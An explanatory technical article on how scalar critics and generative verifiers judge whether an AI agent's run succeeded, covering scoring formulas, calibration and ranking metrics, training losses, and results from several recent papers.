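# Generative Verifiers and Scalar Critics for Judging Whether an AI Agent's Run Succeeded

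## What a trajectory judge predicts and how its quality is measured

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. It takes an action, such as running a shell command or clicking on a web page, reads the result and picks the next action, until it declares the task done or runs out of budget. Neither ending shows whether the task was done, but a second model, called a judge, can read the record of the work and estimate this. Some judges (scalar critics) compute a number directly, while others (generative verifiers) reply in text, often after written reasoning. Which design works better depends on what the judge has to predict and what someone will do with its output.

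### An example run

Suppose a user reports that a calendar library crashes when a program adds one year to 29 February. A coding agent receives the report and a copy of the code inside a container, an isolated computing environment. It searches for the function responsible, opens the file and edits the function to return 28 February. It then runs the library's own tests, and two fail because the edit broke time zone handling. The agent edits the code again, all the tests pass, and it submits its patch, the set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent never saw. The patched function still crashes when one of these tests subtracts a year from 29 February, so the run counts as a failure.

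The trajectory is the full record of such a run: the task, the actions and the observations that followed them. In the notation of Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, $o_0$ is the task, $a_t$ the action at step $t$ and $o_t$ the observation after it, so that the record up to step $t$ is

$$H_t = (o_0, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_t, o_t).$$

If the run ends after $T$ steps, $H_T$ is the trajectory. For any earlier $t$, $H_t$ is a prefix, recorded before anyone knows the outcome. The success label $Y$ is 1 if the run achieved its task and 0 if not. In the calendar example, $Y = 0$, although the last observation before the submission is a clean test run.

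The label a judge tries to predict can be wrong. For coding agents, it usually comes from hidden tests that fail on the original code and should pass on the repaired code. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) labels its training runs this way and warns that such tests can be too specific, or even unrelated to the issue. For web agents, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) had experts review 1,302 trajectories and compared their labels with the benchmarks' own rule-based checks. The rules recognised only 55.9% of the runs that the experts counted as successes. Expert labels are also imperfect, since on a subset that two experts labelled, they agreed on success 89.3% of the time. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) takes its labels from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the target of prediction is another judge's output.

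### Finished and unfinished runs

Once a run is finished, its patch either passes the hidden tests or fails them, regardless of which agent wrote it. The judge's prediction is uncertain only because the judge has no access to those tests.

For an unfinished run the judge has to estimate a probability,

$$q_t = P^{\pi}(Y = 1 \mid H_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, its way of choosing actions. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, read this as a frequency: restart the agent many times from the same prefix and count the share of completions that succeed. Stop the calendar example at the moment when two tests have failed. An agent that reads test output and repairs its edits has a fair chance from there, and an agent that tends to submit regardless has almost none. The prefix is identical in both cases and the correct answer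 is different. The probability also moves in both directions during a run, down after a harmful edit and up after a useful discovery.

*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge to estimate an action value, which is the final reward to expect if the agent takes a given action and then continues as it usually would. At the last action, the submission, the agent has nothing left to do, so the action value is the reward itself, 1 or 0. The same formula therefore applies to both unfinished and finished runs.

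Whether a run will eventually succeed is also a different question from whether its current step is correct. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, argues that "the correct next step" has no clear meaning in long tasks because they allow many valid routes, and uses the final outcome as the only label. In the example, the first edit was a mistake, but the agent could still repair it.

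In practice nobody observes $q_t$ for a coding agent. Restarting from a prefix requires restoring the container's exact state. Zainullina and colleagues explain that containers do not restore reliably, while replaying the earlier actions takes time and can end in a different state. The usual substitute is to give every prefix the label of its run. A prefix with a true success probability of 0.7 is therefore labeled 1 or 0, and a judge can learn the 0.7 only from many similar prefixes.

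### Judges and their uses

A scalar critic takes a trajectory or a prefix of one and outputs a number, without generating any text. It computes the number in one forward pass, using a learned output layer or a probe on the model's internal activations.

A generative verifier gives its verdict as ordinary text, either immediately, with a word such as YES or NO, or after a written analysis. Its score can be the probability the model assigns to YES relative to NO, a number it writes out, or the share of repeated verdicts that are "success".

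Either kind of judge can choose among several runs at the same task, supply the reward for training an agent, or trigger deferral, which means stopping or pausing the agent and handing the decision to a person or a stronger system. Choosing among runs depends only on the order of their scores, so halving every score would not change which run is chosen. Deferral compares one score with a fixed threshold, so the score has to be an accurate probability of success. For example, a rule that calls in a person when the score is below 0.5 works only if runs scored 0.5 succeed about half the time.

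Training an agent requires better scores than choosing among its runs, because the size of the score sets the size of each update. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers that improved the choice among runs by nearly the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When used as training rewards, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The second verifier was worse at separating successes from failures across all runs, and its scores were about three times further from the observed success rates. It is unclear from this experiment which of these two weaknesses caused the collapse.

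### The measures

Some measures need a yes-or-no verdict, so a judge that gives scores needs a cut-off. Precision is the share of runs judged successful that did succeed. Recall for successes is the share of successful runs that the judge passes, and recall for failures is the share of failed runs that it catches. Sadhuka and colleagues, who aim to detect failures, call recall for failures "power" and the share of successful runs wrongly flagged the "false alarm rate". In tests by Lù and colleagues, the most precise language-model judge, built on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall for successes of 83.1%.

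AUROC, which some papers call AUC, doesn't need a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means every successful run scores higher than every failed run, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than guessing. Rescaling the scores doesn't change AUROC if their order stays the same.

Calibration is the property that runs scored $p$ succeed a fraction $p$ of the time. The expected calibration error, ECE, sorts $n$ runs into groups $B_1, \ldots, B_M$ by score, commonly ten groups of equal width, and averages the gap between the success rate and the mean score in each group:

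$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{success rate}(B_m) - \text{mean score}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score $s_i$ and the label $Y_i$, so lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - Y_i)^2.$$

If a run's true success probability is $p$ and the judge reports $s$, the run's expected contribution to the Brier score is $p(1-p) + (s-p)^2$. The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains given the available information. The second is zero only when $s = p$, so a judge gets its best expected Brier score by reporting the true probability.

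Best-of-N directly measures how well a judge chooses among runs. The agent attempts each task N times, and the judge keeps the run it scores highest. RM@N is the share of tasks on which the kept run succeeded. The baseline is the success rate of a run picked at random, and the upper limit is pass@N, the share of tasks on which at least one run succeeded.

### Ten runs, two judges

In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts the same issue ten times and succeeds in six runs. Judge A scores every successful run higher than every failed one, but all its scores are high. Judge B gives every run 0.60, the base rate of success.

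| Run | Outcome | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 2 | success | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 3 | success | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 4 | success | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 5 | success | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 6 | success | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 7 | failure | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 8 | failure | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 9 | failure | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 10 | failure | 0.82 | 0.60 |

Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs of one success and one failure. Judge A orders all 24 correctly, so its AUROC is 1. Judge B ties on all of them, and each tie counts as half, so its AUROC is 12/24, or 0.5.

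To compute the ECE, note that Judge A's scores fall into two of the ten groups. The runs scored above 0.9 have a mean score of 0.95 and all succeeded, a gap of 0.05. The runs scored between 0.8 and 0.9 have a mean score of 0.85 and none succeeded, a gap of 0.85. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. Judge B's scores all fall into one group, with a mean score of 0.60 and a success rate of 0.60, so its ECE is 0.

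Judge A's squared errors add up to 0.018 on the successes and 2.892 on the failures, so its Brier score over the 10 runs is 0.291. Judge B's score is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24.

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| ECE | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Brier score | 0.291 | 0.240 |
| Chance that the kept run of the ten succeeded | 100% | 60% |

Judge B has the better ECE and Brier score, but it is useless because it would give the same answer without reading the runs. Judge A is ideal for choosing between runs, but its current scores don't help with deferral. A rule that calls in a person when the score is below 0.5 would let all four failures through. An engineer can easily fix this by using some labelled runs to fit a function that moves scores above 0.9 towards 1 and scores below 0.9 towards 0. No such function can help Judge B, because it gives every run the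 same score.

Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the scores are grouped. Using one group instead of ten would lower Judge A's ECE from 0.37 to 0.31 without changing any score. Raghu and colleagues also note that replacing every score in a group with the group's average can leave the ECE at zero while removing all the information that separated good runs from bad ones within that group.

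Real judges show both patterns. Raghu and colleagues studied the confidence an agent stated during 201 runs on Tau2-Bench, a benchmark of conversational tasks with tools. Most values were near 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. Fitting a curve to turn these values into better probabilities changed AUROC by 0.01, while a logarithmic score of their quality rose from far below that of a constant base-rate forecast to barely above it. Much like Judge B, the adjusted confidence was right on average but nearly uninformative. In mathematical reasoning, Sadhuka and colleagues report one judge with an AUROC of 0.692 and an ECE of 0.184 on the MATH problem set, and another with an AUROC of 0.602 and an ECE of 0.053 on the easier GSM8K set. The judge that ranked better was therefore less well calibrated.

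### Accuracy and the constant answer

Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is the most familiar measure, but it is easy to misread. With a cut-off of 0.5, both judges in the example call all ten runs successful and score 60%. A program that prints "success" without reading anything gets the same score. Its recall is 100% for successes but 0% for failures, which are what deferral has to catch. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 increases Judge A's accuracy to 100%.

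The accuracy of always answering "success" equals the agent's success rate, which ranges from 5% to 68% across models and task domains in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026). A judge with 65% accuracy would do worse than that constant answer when 68% of runs succeed. When only 5% succeed, the judge would beat it by 60 points but still lose to always answering "failure", which is 95% accurate. Brier scores also need to be compared with a baseline that depends on the success rate, since a constant base-rate forecast gets 0.24 when 60% of runs succeed and about 0.05 when 5% do.

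AUROC does not shift with the base rate in this way, but it can overstate a judge's quality when the runs come from many tasks or when every prefix counts as a separate case. A high value may mean only that the judge recognises hard tasks or tracks how long a run has lasted. Hathidara tested the second possibility on recorded runs in three text-based environments (ALFWorld, TextWorld and WebShop). A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached AUROCs of 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799 respectively. The agent's own confidence, after training for this purpose, reached 0.681, 0.722 and 0.850, beating the simple predictor only on WebShop.

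Hathidara's remedy is to compare successful and failed attempts at the same task and, in the strictest version, only at the same step. The resulting within-task AUROC is the relevant one for choosing among runs. A judge that can identify hard issues but cannot tell successful attempts from failed ones at the same issue will have a good pooled AUROC, but its best-of-N selections will be no better than random.

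## How a scalar critic turns a trajectory into a number

Engineers usually build a scalar critic by replacing the last layer of an ordinary language model with one that outputs a single number. The approach comes from work on mathematical reasoning. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe et al., 2021) trained a model to predict whether a solution reached the correct final answer and used the predictions to choose among solutions. Critics for agents do the same with a longer text that mixes the agent's actions with the output of its tools.

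### From tokens to a score

The input is a trajectory, or a prefix of one, written as a single text with markers that separate the task, the actions and the observations. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer of the network updates every vector with information from the tokens before it. The top layer's output for a token is called the token's final hidden state. The last token's final hidden state can contain information from the whole text.

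To write text, a language model multiplies the hidden state by a large matrix, the unembedding layer, which gives one number for every token in the vocabulary. A scalar critic has a much smaller layer in its place, with one weight for each entry of the hidden state, and so produces a single number. If $h_t$ is the final hidden state at the end of the prefix $H_t$, the score is

$$z_t = w^{\top} h_t + b, \qquad s_t = \sigma(z_t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_t}}.$$

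Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a toy hidden state (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), with weights (0.8, 0.6, 0.7) and $b = -0.4$, the sum $z_t$ is 0.4 − 0.6 + 1.4 − 0.4 = 0.8 and the score is $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$. Some critics leave out the sigmoid and use $z_t$ itself as the score.

Each hidden state depends only on earlier tokens, so the critic can score every prefix of a finished run in one pass by applying the same linear layer at the end of each step. It uses the same computation per token on an obvious failure as on a subtle one, which limits what any one-pass judge can infer.

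### Why the ideal score is a probability

Training adjusts $w$, $b$ and usually the rest of the network to make a loss small on runs with known outcomes. The two common losses are cross-entropy and squared error:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{CE}} = -Y \log s - (1-Y)\log(1-s), \qquad \ell_{\mathrm{SE}} = (s - Y)^2.$$

Both formulas contain only the label $Y$, yet both push the score towards the probability of success. Squared error is the Brier score of a single run, so a score equal to the true probability minimises its expected value. The same holds for cross-entropy. Suppose a prefix occurs many times in the training data and a fraction $q$ of those runs go on to succeed. The average cross-entropy for a score $s$ is

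$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(s) = -q \log s - (1-q)\log(1-s).$$

Its derivative with respect to $s$ is

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}'(s) = \frac{s-q}{s(1-s)}.$$

The derivative is negative when $s$ is below $q$ and positive when it is above, so the average loss is lowest at $s = q$. With unlimited data, $q$ equals $P(Y = 1 \mid H_t)$, the success probability given the prefix. If 70% of runs succeed from some prefix, a score of 0.7 gives an average cross-entropy of 0.61, and a score of 0.9 gives 0.76.

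Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than squared error does. If the critic gives a failed run a score of 0.99, the cross-entropy is 4.6, and at 0.999 it is 6.9. The squared error never exceeds 1.

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* states that, for any input the critic reads, the best possible score is the probability of success given that input. It also proves that the lowest achievable average loss never rises as the prefix grows, provided that the input for a longer prefix still contains all the information in the input for a shorter one. A complete record meets this condition, but a fixed-length summary or a long text with its beginning cut off may not.

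Real critics only approximate the ideal score, because long prefixes almost never occur twice.

### A regression critic for software agents

Zainullina and colleagues used squared error to train a critic for SWE-agent, a framework in which a language model fixes reported software issues by running commands in a container. They collected 6,500 issues from 2,500 Python repositories and had an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B attempt them all. They then fine-tuned the agent on some of the successful runs and repeated the process. This produced 80,000 successful and failed runs by several versions of the agent. Because the chance of success depends on the agent, the critic's instructions name the version that produced each run.

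The critic is initialized from LLaMA 3.1-70B, with a linear layer in place of the unembedding layer. A special token marks the end of each agent turn, and the output at that token estimates the value of the action the agent has just proposed. Outputs at all other tokens are excluded from the loss.

The simplest target for these outputs would be the run's final reward. Zainullina and colleagues instead used TD(λ), a method from reinforcement learning that mixes the final reward with the critic's own estimates at later turns. In its standard form, if the reward comes only at the end and later rewards count in full, the target for turn $t$ is

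$$G_t = (1-\lambda)\,Q_{t+1} + \lambda\,G_{t+1},$$

where $Q_{t+1}$ is the critic's current estimate at the next turn. At the last turn, the target is the reward itself.

For example, a failed run of three turns might have estimates of 0.6 at turn two and 0.5 at turn three. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the target is 0 at turn three, 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 at turn two, and 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.285 at turn one. A sensible first action is therefore penalized less for a later mistake. However, errors in the estimates also enter the targets. In the experiments, $\lambda = 0.7$ led to a higher success rate than 1, which uses only the final reward, or 0, which uses only the next estimate. If the later estimates are correct, the mixture has the same average as the final reward, so the ideal output is still the probability of success.

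Discounting changes the ideal output. It multiplies the reward by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 for every remaining turn, so the score depends on both the chance of success and the number of turns left. Agents guided by critics with lower values of $\gamma$ had shorter runs and solved fewer issues. Zainullina and colleagues inspected the runs and found that a $\gamma$ close to 1 made the agent less likely to skip steps such as reproducing the issue or testing the repair.

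The agent can use the critic's scores in two ways. In one-step lookahead, it proposes several actions, typically four, and executes only the one with the highest score, so the container never has to be restored to an earlier state. Trajectory selection, or best-of-N, keeps the finished run whose last action scores highest. The test set was 50 real software issues chosen at random from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, and the agent started over whenever a run ended without a submission.

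| Use of the critic | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.8% |
| One-step lookahead | 32.4% |
| Selection among 10 runs | 37.6% |
| Lookahead and selection among 10 runs | 44.1% |

These gains show that the critic ranks candidates usefully, but they say little about whether a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance.

The larger critic did better. With lookahead but without the restarts, the success rate was 26.8% with the 70B critic and 21.0% with an 8B version, compared with 16.2% for no critic. Part of the gap between the two critics may exist because the researchers chose the training settings for the 70B model.

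The critic also produced useful scores before the end of a run. Its average scores for successful and failed runs differed slightly at the start, which Zainullina and colleagues took as a sign that it had some ability to judge an issue's difficulty from its description. The gap widened as the runs went on, although lookahead also raised the scores of runs that failed.

### The OpenHands critic

Ordinary software work rarely has the tests that benchmarks use to label every run. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a critic on real conversations between users and OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. They divided the conversations into segments, each beginning with a user's request and ending when the agent declares the work finished. They report 154,000 segments in the text and 151,837 in a detailed count.

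Their main outcome label is code survival. Of the lines that a segment added or changed, it is the fraction that remains in the final merged code:

$$\text{survival} = \frac{\text{segment's lines present in the final merged code}}{\text{all lines the segment added or changed}}.$$

Computing this requires tracing saved code changes back to the segment that made them, which was possible for only 5,349 segments, about 4% of the total. A coarser label, whether the project accepted the proposed change, covers 6%. It assigns the same value to every segment that contributed to the change, even if someone later overwrote that segment's work.

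One outcome label gives very little information about a segment that averages 38,000 tokens. With about 4,300 labelled segments for training, a large network can easily learn coincidental patterns. Wang and colleagues therefore added labels that don't require knowing the outcome. OpenAI's o3 model read every segment and recorded 24 features. Thirteen describe the agent's behaviour, such as insufficient testing or repeating a failed action, nine describe the user's reply, such as a request to undo the work, and two concern infrastructure failures. o3 saw the user's reply if there was one, but never the outcome.

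The critic is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, with added outputs for success and for the features. Leaving out any weighting between the terms, the loss on a segment has the form

$$\ell = m\,\ell_{\text{success}} + \sum_{k} \ell_k,$$

where $m$ is 1 if the segment has an outcome label and 0 if not, and the sum runs over the features that apply. For most segments only the sum remains, but it still trains the network that all the outputs share. For example, the output for insufficient testing can be accurate only if the hidden state reflects whether the agent ran tests. The success output can then use this information, and a few thousand outcome labels may be enough to learn how much it matters.

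The explanation is convincing only if the features are related to success. On SWE-bench, runs with insufficient testing or an incomplete implementation succeeded 21 percentage points less often than runs without these problems. In production, the difference for the same two features was about one point. Segments in which the agent repeated failed actions even succeeded 6 points more often. One of the few strong warning signs was a user's request to undo the work, which was associated with a 13-point lower success rate.

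The feature labels nevertheless improved the choice among runs. Wang and colleagues tested this on 148 SWE-bench issues where some of the eight runs succeeded and others failed. A critic trained on code survival alone picked a successful run for 63.6% of issues, and one also trained on the feature labels did so for 73.8%. A random choice would succeed 57.9% of the time. Both critics had a pooled AUROC of 0.62 on SWE-bench, which did not reflect the improvement.

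The benefit on production segments is less certain. Adding the features raised AUROC from 0.65 to 0.69 for critics trained on code survival but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.58 for critics trained on accepted changes.

The definition of success mattered even more. For the best critic, a segment was successful only if all its code survived. When Wang and colleagues required only half the code to survive, the AUROC on production segments was 0.54. A critic trained with squared error to predict the surviving fraction reached 0.51, and its choices among eight runs were worse than random, at 45.6%. Ideally, the first critic would output the probability that all the code survives, the second the probability that at least half does, and the third the expected surviving fraction. For a production segment, none of these is the probability of passing hidden tests.

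OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026), which announced the critic in March, recommends using it to choose among attempts and to decide whether to continue, refine or stop. Wang and colleagues tested "early stopping" only between attempts, not partway through one. The system accepted the first finished attempt that scored above 0.5 and made no more. This took an average of 1.35 attempts out of a possible eight and beat random selection by 17.7 points.

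### Critics that use the agent's own computation

The critics described so far need only the text of a run. An agent's language model also computes a probability for each token it writes and a hidden state at every position. A small classifier can turn these numbers into a score without a second large model.

Holistic Trajectory Calibration, the method proposed in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* in January 2026, uses the token probabilities. It summarises them in 48 features:

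- 19 describe how confidence changes, mostly from step to step.
- 14 describe the first and last steps.
- 10 describe how stable the probabilities are over the run.
- 5 describe the number of steps and the number of tokens in them.

Logistic regression then computes the score as $\sigma(w^{\top}x + b)$, where $x$ is the list of 48 features. The output layer of a larger critic does the same calculation on the hidden state. The logistic regression model has so few parameters that a few hundred runs are enough to train it.

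The test runs came from agents that used tools to answer questions, including mathematical ones, not from agents that repair software. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the AUROC was 0.752, compared with 0.699 for the average token probability in the last step. On GAIA, which requires planning and several tools, the AUROC was 0.686, compared with 0.607. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the ECE was only 0.031, but the scores separated successes from failures weakly, with an AUROC of 0.644.

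Pooling the runs from seven benchmarks gave an AUROC of 0.843, higher than on any single benchmark. The five features for steps and tokens reached 0.783 on their own. The pooled figure therefore probably reflects differences between easy and hard benchmarks as well as between good and bad runs.

Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, used the hidden states instead. Their first method, Latent Trajectory Dynamics, measures how far the state moves between points such as the end of the agent's reasoning, its action and the resulting feedback. One of its distances is

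$$d(h_t, h_{t+1}) = 1 - \frac{h_t^{\top}h_{t+1}}{\lVert h_t\rVert\,\lVert h_{t+1}\rVert},$$

which is 0 when both states point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Another measure, path efficiency, divides the straight-line distance from the first state to the last by the total distance covered. Logistic regression computes a score from 28 such features.

The Action Representation Probe uses the content of the states rather than their movement. It takes the final hidden state at the last token of each action and averages these states over the run, leaving out the final submit command so that the classifier cannot rely on how the run ended. Principal component analysis reduces the average to 64 numbers, and logistic regression turns these into a score. A fitted curve then adjusts the score to match observed success rates.

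Mammen and colleagues tested Latent Trajectory Dynamics (LTD) and the Action Representation Probe (ARP) on three environments from InterCode, a benchmark for interactive coding. The environments contained 200 Bash command-line tasks, 1,014 SQL database queries and 971 Python problems. Agents built on three open models had at most ten turns per task. Each run was scored by a classifier that had not been trained on it. The comparison also included Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC) and the average token probability, adjusted to match success rates. The table gives the AUROC of all four methods.

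| Agent model | Environment | Success rate | Token probability | HTC | LTD | ARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | Bash | 33.5% | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Qwen 14B | SQL | 71.3% | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| Qwen 14B | Python | 51.0% | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 7B | Bash | 30.3% | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Qwen 7B | SQL | 67.4% | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
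| Qwen 7B | Python | 47.3% | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | Bash | 22.5% | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | SQL | 50.0% | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | Python | 35.6% | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

The action probe ranked runs best in eight of the nine settings. The exception, DeepSeek on Bash, had only about 45 successful runs, so chance may have affected the result there. The evidence for Latent Trajectory Dynamics is weaker, since it beat Holistic Trajectory Calibration in five settings and lost in the other four.

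On SQL with Qwen 14B, the action probe had an AUROC of 0.842, against 0.624 for token probability. Its Brier score was also better, at 0.144 against 0.197 for token probability and about 0.205 for a constant forecast of 71.3%. Token probability had the lower ECE (0.018 against 0.055), but by Brier score it was hardly more informative than the constant forecast.

Each model attempted each task once, so the probe's scores may partly reflect how easy the tasks were, and the experiment cannot show whether the probe would pick the best of several attempts at the same task.

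None of these tests covered unfinished runs either. The current version of Holistic Trajectory Calibration requires complete trajectories. Mammen and colleagues made one prediction per finished run. They argued, without testing it, that the action probe could also work live, because the hidden state already exists when the agent writes an action. But they would apply the probe to the state of a single action after training it on averages over whole runs, so its accuracy on unfinished runs is unknown.

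Both methods based on hidden states need the agent's activations, the internal values of its network. Operators can read these if they run the model themselves, but not if they use it through an interface that returns only text. Holistic Trajectory Calibration needs only token probabilities, which some interfaces provide. Hidden states also differ between models, and Mammen and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each combination of model and environment.

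## How a generative verifier reaches a verdict and a score

A language model can also judge a run without a new output layer. The prompt contains the task, the record of the run, and a question about whether the run succeeded, and the model answers with its ordinary text output. Like the scalar critic, this design comes from work on mathematics. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained language models to grade written solutions, either immediately or after writing an analysis.

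### The original verifiers

In the simpler version, the input is a problem $x$, a proposed solution $y$ and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". Fine-tuning teaches the model to continue with "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones. The score is the probability of "Yes":

$$r_{\text{direct}} = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y).$$

The probability of "Yes" is more useful than the word itself because it can rank solutions that would all get a "Yes". The training loss is cross-entropy, so the ideal score is again the probability that the solution is correct.

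The other version writes an analysis $v$ of the solution before answering. Two analyses of the same solution can lead to different answers, so the verifier writes $K$ of them and averages the resulting probabilities:

$$r_K = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i).$$

Zhang and colleagues used $K = 32$. They call this majority voting, although it averages probabilities and does not count verdicts.

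Writing an analysis lets the verifier do more computation, because each new token requires another pass through the network and later passes can use the results already written. The verifier can therefore redo a calculation, write down the result and compare it with the solution. A one-pass judge has to detect any error within a fixed number of layers.

In one published example, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it. The solution correctly gives a total of 7.5 hours but then divides 90 by 7.5 and reports that editing took 12% of the time. A scalar critic gave this solution 0.84, while the reasoning verifier's average score was 0.25. In one of its analyses, the verifier correctly recalculated the share as 1.5 / 7.5 = 20% but also marked the correct total of 7.5 hours as a mistake. A verifier can therefore reach the correct verdict even when part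 of its explanation is wrong.

Training the reasoning version requires example analyses. For word puzzles, a program can write them. For grade-school mathematics, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write them and kept those with the correct verdict. A guess between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time, so this filter alone lets many poor analyses through. They also gave Gemini a solution that reached the correct answer, which made errors easier to find. The verifier's input never included this solution, in training or in use.

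### Results on mathematics

The best-known results compare a reasoning verifier with no verifier. On GSM8K, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% of problems with one solution per problem and 93.4% when a verifier built on Gemma 2 9B chose among 16 solutions. On MATH500, a set of harder competition problems, the success rate rose from 28% to 44.6% with 32 solutions, although the verifier had been trained only on grade-school problems. On two word puzzles, the rate rose from 5% to 45.3%.

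A scalar critic would also have produced part of these gains. Results on four sets of mathematics questions from the MMLU benchmark include both baselines:

| Questions | Single solution | Chosen by scalar critic | Chosen by reasoning verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
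| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

In abstract algebra, the reasoning verifier beat a single solution by 15.6 percentage points but the scalar critic by only 3.5. Its advantage over the critic was larger on MATH500, where it needed about five solutions to match the critic's result with 32.

The version without reasoning performed about as well as the scalar critic or slightly better, so most of the advantage seems to come from the analysis rather than from answering in words. Training also mattered, since Gemini 1.0 Pro, prompted to act as a judge and given the same 32 attempts, did worse than the smaller fine-tuned Gemma models.

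### Four ways to get a number

Judges of agent runs use several methods to turn text into a score.

| Score | Calculation | Possible values | Needs token probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES against NO | Probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO | Any value from 0 to 1 | Yes |
| Vote share | Fraction of $K$ verdicts that say "success" | $K + 1$ values | No |
| Stated score | The number the verifier writes | The levels of the scale | No |
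| Expected score | Average of all levels, weighted by their probabilities | Any value within the scale | Yes |

**YES against NO.** *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) applied the version without reasoning to coding agents. It fine-tuned a model on 1,318 successful and 1,318 failed trajectories to answer YES or NO. If $l_{\text{yes}}$ and $l_{\text{no}}$ are the logarithms of the two probabilities, the score is

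$$r = \frac{\exp(l_{\text{yes}})}{\exp(l_{\text{yes}}) + \exp(l_{\text{no}})}.$$

The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, which leaves out the probability the model gives to all other tokens. If YES has a probability of 0.30 and NO has 0.10, the score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75.

**Vote share.** A reasoning verifier can judge the same trajectory several times, with the share of "success" verdicts as the score. This works even when only the model's text output is available. The score is noisy when there are few votes. With eight independent verdicts, a share of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.15. More votes reduce this noise but don't correct a mistake the verifier makes every time. The share measures how often the verifier approves a run, so 75% of runs that score 0.75 won't necessarily have succeeded.

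Averaging the probabilities that follow each analysis may give almost the same score as counting votes. In the song example, the average over 32 analyses was 0.2498, very close to 8/32. In an example from MATH500, it was 0.438, or about 14/32. Both values fit what one would expect if each analysis left little doubt about the final word.

**Stated score.** The verifier can also write a score, such as a number from 1 to 10, but different runs often get the same score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly compared a successful run with a failed run at the same task. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave both runs the same score in 26.7% of comparisons, and GPT-5.5, scoring from 1 to 10, did so in 10.9%.

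**Expected score.** The written score leaves out the information in the verifier's probabilities for the other levels of the scale. Suppose a verifier scores runs from 1 to 5. For run A, it gives level 5 a probability of 0.6 and level 4 a probability of 0.4. For run B, it gives levels 5, 4 and 3 probabilities of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20. The most likely score is 5 for both runs, but the expected scores are 4.6 and 4.35, so run A ranks higher.

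### Generative in form, scalar in computation

A single-token verifier generates no text before its score, so it computes the score in one pass, like a scalar critic. The two calculations are in fact nearly identical. Let $h$ be the final hidden state at the point where the answer would begin, and let $u_{\text{yes}}$ and $u_{\text{no}}$ be the weights that the unembedding layer uses for the two tokens. If that layer adds no constants, the score becomes

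$$r = \frac{\exp(u_{\text{yes}}^{\top}h)}{\exp(u_{\text{yes}}^{\top}h) + \exp(u_{\text{no}}^{\top}h)} = \sigma\bigl((u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}})^{\top}h\bigr).$$

This is the scalar critic's formula $\sigma(w^{\top}h + b)$ with $w = u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}$ and $b = 0$. The two methods differ in where training starts, because the weights for YES and NO already reflect how the model uses these words, whereas the critic's new output layer has to learn its weights from labelled runs.

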